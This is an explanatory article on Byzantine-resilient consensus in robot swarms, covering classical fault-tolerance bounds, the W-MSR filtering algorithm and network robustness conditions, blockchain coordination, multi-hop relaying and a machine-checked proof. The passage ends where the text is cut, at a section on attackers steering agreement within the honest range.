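# Byzantine-resilient consensus and blockchain coordination in robot swarms

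## Agreement in a robot swarm and how one bad robot breaks it

A robot swarm is a group of many autonomous robots that work together without a central controller. Each robot follows its own program, senses only its surroundings and exchanges messages only with nearby robots, and the group's behaviour arises from these local exchanges. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) gives the example of a contaminated site such as Fukushima, where rescuers may need the average radiation over a wide area. Robots can measure in many places at once, but a central computer that collected their readings would be a single point of failure, so the robots have to combine the readings themselves. Byzantine-resilient consensus is the study of how they can do so when some of them are broken or controlled by an attacker. In one branch, which dates from a 2016 proposal,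 the robots maintain a blockchain, the kind of shared record that Bitcoin introduced.

A swarm must sometimes agree on a choice from a finite list, such as which of several paths to take or which site to occupy. Swarm researchers call these best-of-n problems. Other times it must agree on a continuous value, such as a common heading, a meeting point, or an estimate of some quantity in the environment. Robots that are far apart and work from different readings will rarely hold exactly the same value, so researchers usually settle for approximate consensus, which the swarm reaches once its highest and lowest values differ by less than a chosen threshold.

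If ten robots in a swarm of a hundred stop working, the other ninety carry on, but a robot that keeps transmitting wrong numbers also misleads every robot that listens to it. For a long time the field expected a swarm to cope with bad robots of any kind simply by being large. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, count this "fault tolerance by redundancy" among the founding assumptions of swarm robotics. Redundancy works as long as the swarm loses only the failed robot's own labour. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (2023) likewise limits it to failures that do not influence what other robots do. Winfield and Nembrini, whose work Strobel and colleagues (2020) review, had already argued that a complete failure, such as a loss of power,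 does much less harm than a partial one.

### Kinds of fault, and how many

A crashed robot sends nothing, so its neighbours can in principle notice the silence. In one early detection scheme, all robots flashed their lights in synchrony, so a dead robot stood out because it stayed dark. The scheme cannot detect a robot that flashes on time but sends false information.

A Byzantine robot is one that departs from its specified behaviour for any reason, such as a loose screw under a sensor, a programming error or a hacker. The term comes from a 1982 paper on treacherous generals, discussed below. Robots that follow the protocol are called honest, even if their sensors are a little noisy.

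Theorems about networks distinguish malicious robots from Byzantine ones, usually with the definitions that LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) give in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. A malicious robot can change its value as it likes and collude with others, but it must send the same value to all its neighbours. A Byzantine robot can also send different values to different neighbours at the same moment. The difference therefore lies in the communication channel and has little to do with motive. When robots broadcast by radio or watch one another with sensors, all neighbours receive the same signal, so Liao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks*, regard the malicious model as generally the appropriate one for robot networks. Full Byzantine behaviour becomes possible when robots send each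 other private messages.

A guarantee must also specify how many bad robots it covers. The F-total assumption allows at most F in the whole swarm. The F-local assumption allows at most F among the neighbours of each honest robot, which can permit far more overall. For example, in a ring of twelve robots where each is in contact only with the robot on either side, the bad robots could be at positions 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Every honest robot then has exactly one bad neighbour, so the swarm satisfies the F-local assumption with F = 1 even though half its robots are bad. Whether the honest robots can still agree depends on the network, and in a ring like this one they are unlikely to. A third variant limits the bad robots to a fraction of each honest robot's neighbours.

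### What counts as agreement

LeBlanc and colleagues set two conditions, agreement and safety. Agreement means that the values of all honest robots converge to one number. Safety means that no honest robot's value ever leaves the honest range, the interval between the lowest and highest values that honest robots held at the start. Together these imply validity, which means that the number the robots agree on lies inside the honest range.

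Validity requires only that the final value fall within the range of the honest robots' initial readings. That value need not be the true one, or even the average of those readings, so validity is more useful when the readings are close together. If every working sensor reads between 20 and 22, any number in that interval is a fair estimate, but without validity the error has no limit. In a moving flock, validity prevents one robot from pulling the rest in a direction that none of them had chosen.

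### Averaging, and the robot that never moves

The standard way to reach approximate consensus is the linear consensus protocol. At each step every robot replaces its value by a weighted average of its own value and those it has just received:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the value of robot i at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that robot i gives to robot j. The sum runs over robot i and its neighbours, and the weights are positive and add up to one. A simple choice is equal weights, which a robot can set without knowing the wider network. For example, a robot with three neighbours gives a weight of one quarter to its own value and to each of theirs. In a fixed network with only honest robots, this rule makes all values converge to the same value if at least one robot's information can reach every other robot, directly or through relays.

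Suppose four robots in a corridor, all within communication range of one another, must agree on a meeting point by repeatedly averaging their positions. Three honest robots propose 10, 20 and 30 metres from the entrance. The fourth always broadcasts 100 metres, whatever it receives. After one step each honest robot holds (10 + 20 + 30 + 100) / 4 = 40, which is already outside the range the honest robots proposed. The next steps give 55, 66.25 and about 74.7. Each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 100, so the honest robots reach 95.5 after ten steps and 99.7 after twenty. They agree with one another throughout, but the value they share converges to the attacker's.

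The harm comes from the fourth robot never changing its value, not from how extreme that value is. The rule counts the value again at every step, so its effect never fades. If the robot had been honest and started at 100, all four would have met at 40 and stayed there.

Distance from the stubborn robot doesn't protect an honest one either. Suppose three robots form a line, with the stubborn one at one end holding 80 and the two honest ones starting at 20. The far robot hears only the middle one, but both drift toward 80. In the first three steps the middle robot moves to 40, 46.7 and 52.2, and the far robot follows with 20, 30 and 38.3. After twenty steps both are above 78. Adding robots slows the process but doesn't change the outcome. In a swarm of a hundred, all in contact, one stubborn robot would still halve the gap between the others' values and its own about every 69 steps.

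### How many liars any method can survive

Computer scientists knew of this problem long before robot swarms existed. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Some of the group are traitors, possibly including the commander. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. A robot that reports a sensor reading to the rest of the swarm is in the commander's position.

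With three generals and one traitor, the task is impossible if messages are unsigned. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 must attack. By the same reasoning, if Lieutenant 2 is loyal and heard "retreat", he must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently. The same limit applies to larger groups. If a method allowed 3F generals to withstand F traitors, three generals could use it to withstand one traitor by each simulating a third of the larger group, which the first argument shows is impossible. Withstanding F Byzantine participants therefore requires at least 3F + 1 participants in total.

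Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. The lieutenants tell one another what order the commander gave them, and each follows the majority. If a lieutenant lies, the two loyal lieutenants each still have two true reports and only one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants end up with the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. Approximate agreement seems easier, but Lamport and colleagues prove that it requires just as many generals, even when they need only attack within ten minutes of one another.

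The half of this result showing that agreement is possible assumes that every message arrives intact and that the receiver knows who sent it and can detect a missing message. The basic algorithm also assumes that every general can send messages directly to every other. A swarm of moving robots with short-range radios meets few of these conditions reliably.

If nobody can forge an honest general's signature or alter what he signed, and anyone can check it, then a commander who signs both "attack" and "retreat" exposes himself as soon as the lieutenants compare the two orders. Lamport and colleagues give an algorithm for signed messages that works for any number of traitors, provided that the loyal generals can reach one another through loyal generals. The algorithm guarantees that the honest robots all use the same report, but a robot with a broken sensor can still sign a false reading. If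 the robots then vote on the reports or take their median, the honest robots still have to be in the majority.

Where robots must relay messages for one another, the shape of the network also limits how many faulty robots the swarm can tolerate. The connectivity of a network is the smallest number of robots whose removal would cut it into separate parts (or, if every robot hears every other, the number of robots minus one). *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) proved that the members can reach unanimity exactly when the number of faulty members, F, is less than a third of the total and less than half of the connectivity. The second condition requires a connectivity of at least 2F + 1, which provides 2F + 1 separate routes between any two robots, so at least F + 1 copies of a message arrive unaltered and form a majority. With only 2F routes, the receiver may get two versions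 in equal numbers. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) had found the same two conditions whether or not the participants know the network's layout.

Broadcast radio relaxes these requirements because a robot cannot send different messages to different neighbours without the others hearing them. In *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019) showed that yes-or-no decisions require each robot to have at least 2F neighbours and the network to have a connectivity of at least ⌊3F/2⌋ + 1, and that these conditions are exact. For F = 3, the required connectivity falls from 7 to 5.

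Their example of a ring of five robots with one liar shows where the saving comes from. Robot 1 sends a message to robot 4 by two routes, one through robots 2 and 3 and one through robot 5. If robot 3 alters the message, robot 2 overhears the altered version and reports it to robot 1. Robot 1 cannot tell whether robot 2 or robot 3 is lying, but because there is only one liar, robot 5 must be honest. From then on, robot 1 can trust whatever robot 4 sends through robot 5.

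| What the messages allow | Robots needed against F bad ones | Network needed |
|---|---|---|
| No signatures, private messages to each neighbour | 3F + 1 | Connectivity of 2F + 1 |
| No signatures, all neighbours hear the same | 2F + 1 | Connectivity of 3F/2 (rounded down) + 1, and 2F neighbours each |
| Unforgeable signatures | No fixed ratio for passing on a report; an honest majority for a vote | A path of honest robots between any two honest robots |

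These limits apply to any method, and the methods that reach them are demanding. The algorithm of Khan and colleagues assumes that the robots act in step and that each knows the whole network, and it runs one phase for every possible set of up to F bad robots. For 24 robots and F = 3, it would take 2,325 phases, each with 24 rounds of messages. LeBlanc and colleagues also criticize earlier algorithms of this family as too demanding, which led them to develop W-MSR, a much less demanding rule in which each robot discards the most extreme values it receives before averaging.

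### Blockchain terms

A blockchain is a shared record, and every robot keeps a copy of it. To add to the record, a robot writes a message, called a transaction, and signs it with a private key so that everyone can tell which key it came from. Robots bundle transactions into blocks. Each block contains a short fingerprint (a hash) of the block before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its block no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. When groups of robots lose contact, each group may add different blocks to the record, which produces a fork. When they meet again, they compare the two versions and keep the one that ranks higher under an agreed rule. Transactions found only in the discarded version go back into the queue for a later block.

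A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. Every robot runs it on the same inputs in the same order and gets the same result. Ethereum, which most of the robot experiments use, was the first widely used platform for such programs. In a swarm, a contract can collect the robots' readings, reject some, and compute the collective estimate, so the robots no longer average readings on their own.

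Proof-of-work is Bitcoin's rule for deciding who may add a block. Participants compete to be first to find a number that, when included in the block, makes its hash fall below a target. This usually takes many attempts, but others can check the result with a single hash. Participants accept the version of the record with the most work behind it, so an attacker needs more computing power than all the others combined to outpace them. However, honest participants also use energy to compute hashes, and small battery-powered robots have little to spare.

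Proof-of-authority replaces the puzzle with a list of approved robots that take turns signing blocks. In the version Strobel and colleagues (2023) used, at least 15 seconds must pass between blocks, and in a swarm of 24 a robot may sign only one block in any 13, so no minority can write the record alone. If the robot whose turn it is cannot be reached, another may sign in its place, but that block carries less weight when the robots compare forks. Once an attacker controls more than half of the approved robots, the record is no longer trustworthy.

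In a Sybil attack, one robot poses as many. Every limit above depends on the number of participants, and a robot that can invent ten identities counts as ten. Signatures prevent it from impersonating an existing robot but not from generating new keys. A defence therefore has to tie influence to something a robot cannot multiply at will, such as computing power, a scarce digital token or a place on a closed list.

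### The collective sensing task

Most of the blockchain experiments use the same task. Robots roam a floor of black and white tiles and must agree on the share of white tiles or, in the best-of-n version, on the more common colour. Strobel and colleagues (2023) concede that a single robot could make the estimate alone, though nothing would correct the result if that robot were faulty. The task is useful because the experimenter knows the right answer and can measure exactly how far a robot that reports false values moves the swarm from it.

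Their set-up is typical. The standard arena is a square with 1.9-metre sides and 1,444 tiles of 5 by 5 centimetres, a quarter of them white. The robots wander at random, turning away from obstacles, and exchange data only within about 10 centimetres of each other. Each robot reads the colour beneath it once per second, and its own estimate is the fraction of its readings that are white. Early estimates are rough. Even if the readings were independent, twenty of them would leave a typical error of about ten percentage points. A method that rejects outliers may therefore reject an honest robot that has not yet seen much of the floor.

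In most runs, the Byzantine robots report 0% white whatever they see. A hostile robot might do this on purpose, but a robot would also do it if its wheels spun on a black tile, its sensor sat at the wrong height, or its software crashed before its estimate changed from the starting value of zero. In other runs, the Byzantine robots report 0% or 100% at random, or any percentage in between.

The main measure is the absolute error, the difference in percentage points between the swarm's estimate and the true share. A swarm that settles on 27% when the true share is 25% has an error of 2 points. If six of 24 robots report 0% and the rest report the true 25%, a single average is 18.75%, an error of 6.25 points. Repeated linear averaging with the same six robots would end at 0%, an error of 25 points. The experimenters also record the convergence time, the time until every robot has learned that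 the estimate has settled.

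## W-MSR: discarding extreme values before averaging

In the corridor example, the honest robots went wrong because each averaged every value it received, including the attacker's. An honest robot usually cannot tell which of its neighbours is lying, but it may be able to assume that no more than F of them are. W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced) needs only that assumption. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) introduced the rule, and LeBlanc and colleagues worked out which networks it succeeds in.

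### One round of the algorithm

At every time step, each honest robot i goes through three steps.

1. It collects its neighbours' current values and sorts them.
2. It looks at the values strictly larger than its own. If there are F or more, it discards the F largest, and if there are fewer than F, it discards them all. It treats the values strictly smaller than its own in the same way.
3. It replaces its own value by a weighted average of that value and the ones it has kept.

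As a formula, the third step is

xᵢ(t+1) = Σ wᵢⱼ(t) xⱼ(t), summed over all j in Jᵢ \ Rᵢ(t)

where Jᵢ is the set made up of robot i and its neighbours, and Rᵢ(t) is the set of robots whose values robot i has just discarded. The weights again add up to one, now over the values the robot has kept, and each is at least some fixed positive number α. The examples below use equal weights.

With F = 1, the corridor example again has honest robots at 10, 20 and 30 metres and an attacker that always broadcasts 100.

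- The robot at 10 receives 20, 30 and 100. All three are larger than its own value, so it discards the largest, 100. It has nothing below it to discard. It moves to (10 + 20 + 30) / 3 = 20.
- The robot at 20 receives 10, 30 and 100. It discards 100 from above and 10 from below, and moves to (20 + 30) / 2 = 25.
- The robot at 30 receives 10, 20 and 100. It also discards 100 and 10, and moves to (30 + 20) / 2 = 25.

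In the next round the robot at 20 moves to 23.3 while the other two stay at 25, and after five rounds all three are within 10 centimetres of one another. The same attacker moved them to 100 under plain averaging. The attacker still has some influence, since the three would have met at 20 without it, but it cannot move them out of the honest range.

A robot could instead ignore any neighbour whose value differs from its own by more than a fixed threshold. Zhang and Sundaram argue that an attacker can get around such a rule by waiting until the honest values have drawn close together, then keeping its own value just inside the threshold and slowly dragging the group along. This attack fails against W-MSR, which discards a false value above every honest value no matter how close to them it lies.

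### The older MSR family

In 1986, Dolev, Lynch and colleagues proposed discarding extreme values before averaging, for networks in which every member hears every other. Zhang and Sundaram report that this method needs more than 3F members when they act synchronously and more than 5F when they act asynchronously. In 1994, Kieckhafer and Azadmanesh extended it to a family of algorithms called Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or MSR.

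LeBlanc and colleagues list three differences between MSR and W-MSR. An MSR robot always removes the F largest and F smallest values on its list, even if its own is among them, but a W-MSR robot never discards its own value. A W-MSR robot uses every value it keeps, while an MSR robot may average only some of them. W-MSR also allows unequal weights in the average.

In the corridor, a robot gains nothing by keeping its own value. Three robots running MSR would all sort the same four numbers, drop 10 and 100, and reach 25 in one step. In a sparser network, robots sort different lists, and a robot that drops its own value may discard the only one it knows came from an honest robot. The proof that W-MSR converges also depends on each robot keeping its own value.

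### Safety holds in any network

W-MSR guarantees safety in every network, meaning that no honest value ever leaves the honest range. If an honest robot receives values higher than any honest robot currently holds, they must come from bad neighbours, of which it has at most F. These values are therefore among the F largest it receives, and it discards them. It discards values that are too low for the same reason. The values it keeps all lie between the lowest and highest current honest values, and so does any average of them. The range of honest values therefore cannot grow from one step to the next.

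This argument fails if F is too small. If a fifth robot in the corridor also broadcast 100 while the others still assumed F = 1, each honest robot would discard one 100 and keep the other, and all three would drift towards 100. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) describes F as the level of caution an operator chooses from past experience, perhaps with a safety margin. Lost messages do not endanger safety, because a robot that misses a neighbour's message still discards up to F values on each side. However, it then has less honest information and may converge more slowly.

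A large F also causes problems, because robots discard more values from honest neighbours and, in some networks, ignore one another's values altogether.

### Eight honest robots that never agree

LeBlanc and colleagues illustrate this with eight robots in two groups of four, X and Y. Each robot is connected to the other three in its group and to two in the other group. The network's connectivity is 5, which by the classical limits is enough for eight robots to reach unanimity even if two are Byzantine.

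Now suppose all eight robots are honest and run W-MSR with F = 2. The robots in X start at 10 and those in Y at 20. Each robot in X receives three 10s and two 20s. The two 20s are the only values above its own, so it discards both, averages the 10s and stays at 10. Each robot in Y discards its two 10s and stays at 20. The same happens at every later step, so the two groups never agree, even without an attacker.

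LeBlanc and colleagues show how to build a network of any size in which W-MSR can stall even though the connectivity is about half the number of robots, plus F − 1. With 100 robots and F = 5, the connectivity is 54, whereas a method that relays messages along separate routes would need only 11.

In W-MSR, a robot sends its neighbours only its own current value and never relays another robot's. Whether robots outside a group can change its values therefore depends on how many direct neighbours a single member has outside the group. Connectivity is the wrong measure here because it counts routes that pass through other robots.

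### Reachable sets and robust networks

A set of robots is r-reachable if at least one robot in it has at least r neighbours outside the set. In the eight-robot network, X and Y are both 2-reachable, but neither is 3-reachable. A network is r-robust if, for every pair of non-empty sets with no robot in common, at least one of the two sets is r-reachable. The definition considers pairs because agreement fails when two groups keep different values, but if only one group's value is fixed, the other group can move towards it.

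Suppose we add one link to the eight-robot network, between a robot x in X and a robot y in Y. Robot x now receives three 20s. It discards two, keeps the third, and moves to (4 × 10 + 20) / 5 = 12. At the next step, the other robots in X receive that 12 along with their two 20s. They discard the 20s, keep the 12, and also begin to move. One robot with F + 1 neighbours outside its group is enough to start the whole group moving.

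This works only if that robot is honest. An attacker who controls x and y, which F = 2 permits, can hold x at 10 and y at 20. The six honest robots each have only two neighbours in the other group, so they are stuck again. The swarm therefore needs enough well-placed robots that the attacker cannot control them all, and LeBlanc and colleagues capture this with a second number, s. A network is (r, s)-robust if every pair of non-empty sets with no robot in common meets at least one of these conditions:

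- every robot in one of the two sets has at least r neighbours outside that set;
- across the two sets together, at least s robots have at least r neighbours outside their own set.

When s = 1 this is the same as r-robustness. A second extra link between X and Y, joining two other robots, would give four robots three outside neighbours each. X and Y would then satisfy the condition for r = s = 3, but the definition requires every other pair of sets to satisfy it too.

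### The main theorem

LeBlanc and colleagues prove that, if the network is fixed and at most F robots in the whole swarm are malicious, W-MSR achieves safety and agreement if and only if the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust. With F = 0, W-MSR becomes plain linear averaging, and the condition reduces to the standard requirement that information from at least one robot can reach all the others.

To show that the condition is necessary, suppose a network is not (F+1, F+1)-robust. It then contains two separate sets for which both conditions fail. Suppose every robot in one set starts at a low value a, every robot in the other starts at a higher value b, and any remaining robots start in between. At most F robots across the two sets have F + 1 or more neighbours outside their own set. Suppose the attacker controls exactly those robots and holds their values constant. Each set still contains an honest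 robot with at most F neighbours outside the set. For the honest robot in the low set, only those neighbours can have values above a, so it discards all their values above a and stays at a. An honest robot in the high set likewise stays at b, so the swarm never agrees.

The proof that the condition is sufficient works by contradiction. By the safety argument, the highest honest value never rises and the lowest never falls, so they approach limits H and L, respectively. Suppose H is greater than L, and choose a margin e small enough that H − e is above L + e. The high group is all robots, honest or not, with values above H − e, and the low group is all those with values below L + e. The groups do not overlap, and each contains an honest robot, because the highest honest value never drops below H and the lowest never rises above L.

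Robustness now guarantees an honest robot with at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group. If every robot in one group has that many, the honest robots in that group do too. If instead F + 1 robots across the two groups have that many, at least one of them is honest, since only F robots are bad.

Say this robot is in the high group. Its outside neighbours hold values of at most H − e. It discards at most F values below its own, so it keeps at least one of theirs, with a weight of at least α. Everything else it keeps is at most the highest honest value, which after a long enough wait is below H + d, for a d as small as we like. Its next value is therefore at most

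(1 − α)(H + d) + α(H − e) = H − αe + (1 − α)d

If d is small enough, this is below H, and the robot has dropped out of a slightly narrower high group. Honest robots already outside that group cannot enter it, because each gives a weight of at least α to its own value. The same reasoning applies to the low group. Repeating the argument with ever narrower margins removes at least one honest robot from one of the groups at each step. With N honest robots, one group has none left after at most N steps. If it is the high group, every honest value is now below H, which is impossible because the highest honest value never falls below H. The limits H and L must therefore be equal, and the honest robots agree.

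The argument shows that the gap closes eventually, but it gives no practical estimate of how fast.

LeBlanc and colleagues extend the result to changing networks, provided that the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust at least once in every fixed number of steps. They also simulated a network of 14 robots with F = 1, in which the robot with the most neighbours was malicious. It drove the others outside their initial range under linear averaging, but under W-MSR they agreed on a value within that range. When the researchers deleted about half the links at random in nine of every ten steps, the W-MSR robots still agreed, but more slowly. A network of moving robots can lose robustness for much longer, so the robots may have to control their positions to preserve it.

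### Local limits and Byzantine robots

The F-local assumption may be more realistic for a large swarm, but it doesn't limit the total number of bad robots, so F + 1 well-placed robots may all be bad. LeBlanc and colleagues compensate by requiring more neighbours. In a (2F+1)-robust network, at least one of any two non-overlapping groups contains a robot with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. When the proof applies this to the high and low groups of honest robots, at most F of that robot's outside neighbours are bad, and it discards at most F of the rest, so at least one honest outside value remains.

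Their necessary condition for this case is weaker, only (F+1)-robustness, and networks between the two bounds may or may not work. A network of ten robots with F = 1 shows that the stronger requirement cannot be lowered by one. Two honest robots, x₁ and x₂, start at 0 and 100, and every other honest robot starts at 50. Robot x₁ listens to only two robots. One is malicious and always reports 0. The other reports 50, the only value above x₁'s own, so x₁ discards it and stays at 0. Robot x₂ is in the mirror-image position, with a malicious neighbour that always reports 100, so it stays at 100. The network is 2-robust and no honest robot has more than one malicious neighbour, but the swarm never agrees. The ring of twelve robots described earlier does not meet even the necessary condition. In two separate pairs of adjacent robots, each robot has only one neighbour outside its pair, so the ring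 is not 2-robust.

Byzantine robots are harder to resist than malicious ones. Suppose one group of honest robots is at the low value and another is at the high value. A malicious robot must broadcast the same value to both groups, but a Byzantine robot can send the low value to the low group and the high value to the high group, which keeps each group at its current value. Links to Byzantine robots therefore do not help bring the groups together, so the condition applies only to the network that remains without those robots.

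Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012) independently studied this problem in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*. Their setting allows private messages and one-way links, as when one robot's radio reaches further than another's. They found an exact condition for F-total Byzantine faults and gave a more intuitive version of it in a second part of the report. LeBlanc and colleagues show that the same condition can be stated compactly in terms of robustness. Whichever F robots are bad, the network among the honest ones must be (F+1)-robust. They also extend the condition to F-local Byzantine faults. Both teams thus found that information must pass directly between groups of robots with enough redundancy.

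| Bad robots | Condition on the network | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-total, malicious | Whole network (F+1, F+1)-robust | Yes | Yes |
| F-local, malicious | Whole network (F+1)-robust | Yes | No |
| F-local, malicious | Whole network (2F+1)-robust | No | Yes |
| F-total, Byzantine | Network among honest robots (F+1)-robust | Yes | Yes |
| F-local, Byzantine | Network among honest robots (F+1)-robust | Yes | Yes |

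An operator who does not know which kind of attacker to expect can aim for a (2F+1)-robust network. Removing up to F neighbours from each robot still leaves the honest network (F+1)-robust, so a (2F+1)-robust network meets the condition in every row of the table.

If the limit is instead a fraction f of each honest robot's neighbours, each robot sets its own F from the number of neighbours it has. The network tolerates malicious robots if, for any two non-overlapping groups, at least one robot in them has more than a fraction 2f of its neighbours outside its own group (40% when f = 20%).

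### How many bad robots, and how many neighbours

No network of n robots can be more than ⌈n/2⌉-robust, because if the swarm is split into two halves, no robot can have more than ⌈n/2⌉ neighbours in the other half. A complete network, in which every robot hears every other, reaches this maximum for every value of s. W-MSR in a complete network therefore tolerates F malicious robots as long as F + 1 is at most ⌈n/2⌉, so n must be at least 2F + 1. Against Byzantine robots, the same calculation applies to the n − F honest robots, so n must be at least 3F + 1. These bounds are the same under the F-local assumption, because each honest robot has every bad robot as a neighbour.

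In any network, each robot also needs at least 2F neighbours against malicious robots and at least 2F + 1 against Byzantine ones. The table gives the largest F for three swarm sizes and the fewest neighbours each robot could have at that F.

| Robots in the swarm | Most malicious robots | Neighbours each robot needs | Most Byzantine robots | Neighbours each robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
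| 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 24 | 11 | 22 | 7 | 15 |

When every robot hears every other, W-MSR matches the classical limits for tolerating F bad robots, which are 2F + 1 robots for broadcast messages and 3F + 1 for private ones. Its simplicity therefore doesn't reduce the number of bad robots it can tolerate. But the highest tolerances require nearly complete networks. A swarm of five can withstand two malicious robots only if all five are in contact, and in a swarm of 24 that must withstand eleven, each robot has to hear at least 22 of the other 23.

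These neighbour counts are necessary but not sufficient. In the eight-robot example, each robot has five neighbours, one more than the four needed for F = 2, but W-MSR still stalls. The same network works with F = 1 because it is (2, 2)-robust. Where links are scarce, an operator may do better to assume fewer bad robots, because setting F too high can make honest groups ignore each other.

### Checking robustness and building it in

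A robot running W-MSR only has to sort a short list and take an average. Confirming that the network is robust is harder for whoever deploys the swarm, because it means checking every pair of separate groups of robots. There are 3,025 such pairs for 8 robots, about 2.4 million for 14, and about 141 billion for 24. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient method for arbitrary networks in 2013. Yuan and Ishii point to a later attempt that uses mixed-integer linear programming, a general technique for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The robots cannot easily check robustness themselves, since each sees only its own neighbours.

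It is easier to build a network that is robust from the start. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an (r, s)-robust network stays (r, s)-robust when a new robot joins, provided the newcomer hears at least r + s − 1 robots already in it. For W-MSR, that means 2F + 1 links from any robots in the network. With F = 1, a swarm of 24 can be built from three fully connected robots by giving each newcomer three links. It then has 66 links, compared with 276 in a complete network. With F = 2, the swarm starts from five fully connected robots, each newcomer gets five links, and the total is 105.

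Adding links never reduces robustness, and if each robot loses up to k of its incoming links, r falls by at most k. A designer can therefore allow for link failures by starting with a larger r than the swarm needs. However, robots with short-range radios cannot choose their links freely, because the links depend on where the robots are.

An (F+1, F+1)-robust network has a connectivity of at least ⌊3F/2⌋ + 1 and gives each robot at least 2F neighbours. Khan and colleagues showed that yes-or-no decisions by broadcast require these same minimums. High connectivity does not guarantee high robustness, however, as the eight-robot example shows. That network has a connectivity of 5, but LeBlanc and colleagues give a more robust network with a connectivity of only 3.

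### Relaying messages over several hops

If robots pass on one another's values, a sparse network can become robust without new links. Yuan and Ishii generalize W-MSR so that a robot also uses values from robots up to l hops away, where one hop is a direct link.

In a ring of four robots, numbered in order, suppose robots 1 and 2 are at 10, robots 3 and 4 are at 20, and F = 1. Under ordinary W-MSR, robot 1 receives 10 from robot 2 and 20 from robot 4. It discards the 20 and stays at 10, and the other robots are stuck in the same way. With two hops, robot 1 also receives robot 3's value, once through robot 2 and once through robot 4, so it has three messages of 20. A single Byzantine robot could have falsified at most two of them: robot 4 could have falsified its own value and the one it relayed, but not the copy that came through robot 2, and robot 3 could have falsified its own value, but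 not robot 4's. Robot 1 therefore discards two of the three messages, keeps one 20, and moves to (10 + 10 + 20) / 3 = 13.3, which breaks the deadlock.

The rule has to count robots rather than values, because one malicious robot can corrupt several messages. In an example from Yuan and Ishii, robot 1 holds 2 and receives 4, 10 and 100 from its neighbours, the last from a malicious robot. Another robot, two hops away, holds 8 and sends it to robot 1 by three routes, but the malicious robot changes the copy it relays to 100. Robot 1 now has two false values, so discarding only one would leave a 100 in the average. The rule therefore discards the longest run of extreme messages that some F robots could have sent or altered. The malicious robot could have produced both 100s but neither sent nor relayed the 10, so robot 1 discards the two 100s and averages 2, 4, 8, 8 and 10 to get 6.4.

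Yuan and Ishii prove that this version succeeds against F malicious robots if and only if the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust with l hops. The definition counts separate routes of at most l hops from robots outside the group, rather than direct outside neighbours, and excludes routes that rely on a possibly bad robot as a relay. One of their networks, in which each robot has four neighbours, tolerates one malicious robot when messages travel one hop and two when they can travel two hops. If messages can travel any distance, the condition matches a known condition for exact yes-or-no agreement by flooding, where robots relay their values across the whole network.

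The swarm needs at least 2F + 1 robots, each with at least 2F neighbours, however many hops the messages travel. The robots must also know the layout of the network up to l hops away, send more messages and do more computation. A bad relay must not be able to disguise the route a message took. Yuan and Ishii argue that the receiver can detect such tampering if each robot can identify the neighbour that sent it a message, for example by a digital signature.

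Relaying also adds delay, but the results so far assume that all robots update at the same time. When they update at different times, two robots may act on different values from the same malicious robot, which gives the malicious robot some of the power of a Byzantine one. For this case, Yuan and Ishii prove that (2F+1)-robustness with l hops is sufficient, while (F+1, F+1)-robustness is only necessary. In the one-hop case without delays, earlier work made the weaker condition sufficient again by having the robots communicate at random moments.

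Other variants address the limits of real hardware. Liao and colleagues list versions for robots that communicate only when an event triggers them to, for values with limited precision, and for vehicles whose velocity must be controlled as well as their position. Yuan and Ishii mention proposals to strengthen a network with a few trusted robots, which designers protect well enough to assume they never fail.

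### A machine-checked proof

In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) checked the main theorem with Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Their proof covers malicious robots under the F-total assumption in a fixed network. The work took six person-months and about 11,000 lines of code.

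They first had to settle what the theorem claimed, because its original wording allowed two readings:

- For every choice of bad robots, their behaviour and the starting values, the honest robots agree if and only if the network is robust.
- The honest robots agree for every such choice if and only if the network is robust.

The first reading is false. If the eight robots in the earlier example all start at 10, they agree immediately, although their network is not (3, 3)-robust. Tekriwal and colleagues proved the second reading, that only a robust network can guarantee consensus for every choice of initial values. LeBlanc and colleagues probably meant this one, since their definition of consensus already requires success for any initial values.

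The formal proof also filled several gaps in the 2013 proof, none of which invalidated the theorem. The 2013 argument for sufficiency used only the case in which F + 1 robots across the two groups have enough outside neighbours, and left out the case in which every robot in one group does. To cover that case, Tekriwal and colleagues had to prove that each group always contains an honest robot. They also worked through the safety argument case by case, which the original only outlined, and constructed a complete counterexample, including the weights, for networks that are not robust.

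The checked proof treats values as exact real numbers, but a robot's processor rounds them. Tekriwal and colleagues leave rounding, changing networks and the verification of an actual implementation to future work.

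## What W-MSR cannot prevent: steering inside the honest range

Zhang and Sundaram acknowledge that W-MSR's guarantee still lets an attacker influence where in the honest range the agreed value falls. The attacker steers the agreement towards a value it prefers by sending false values that are plausible enough to pass the filter.

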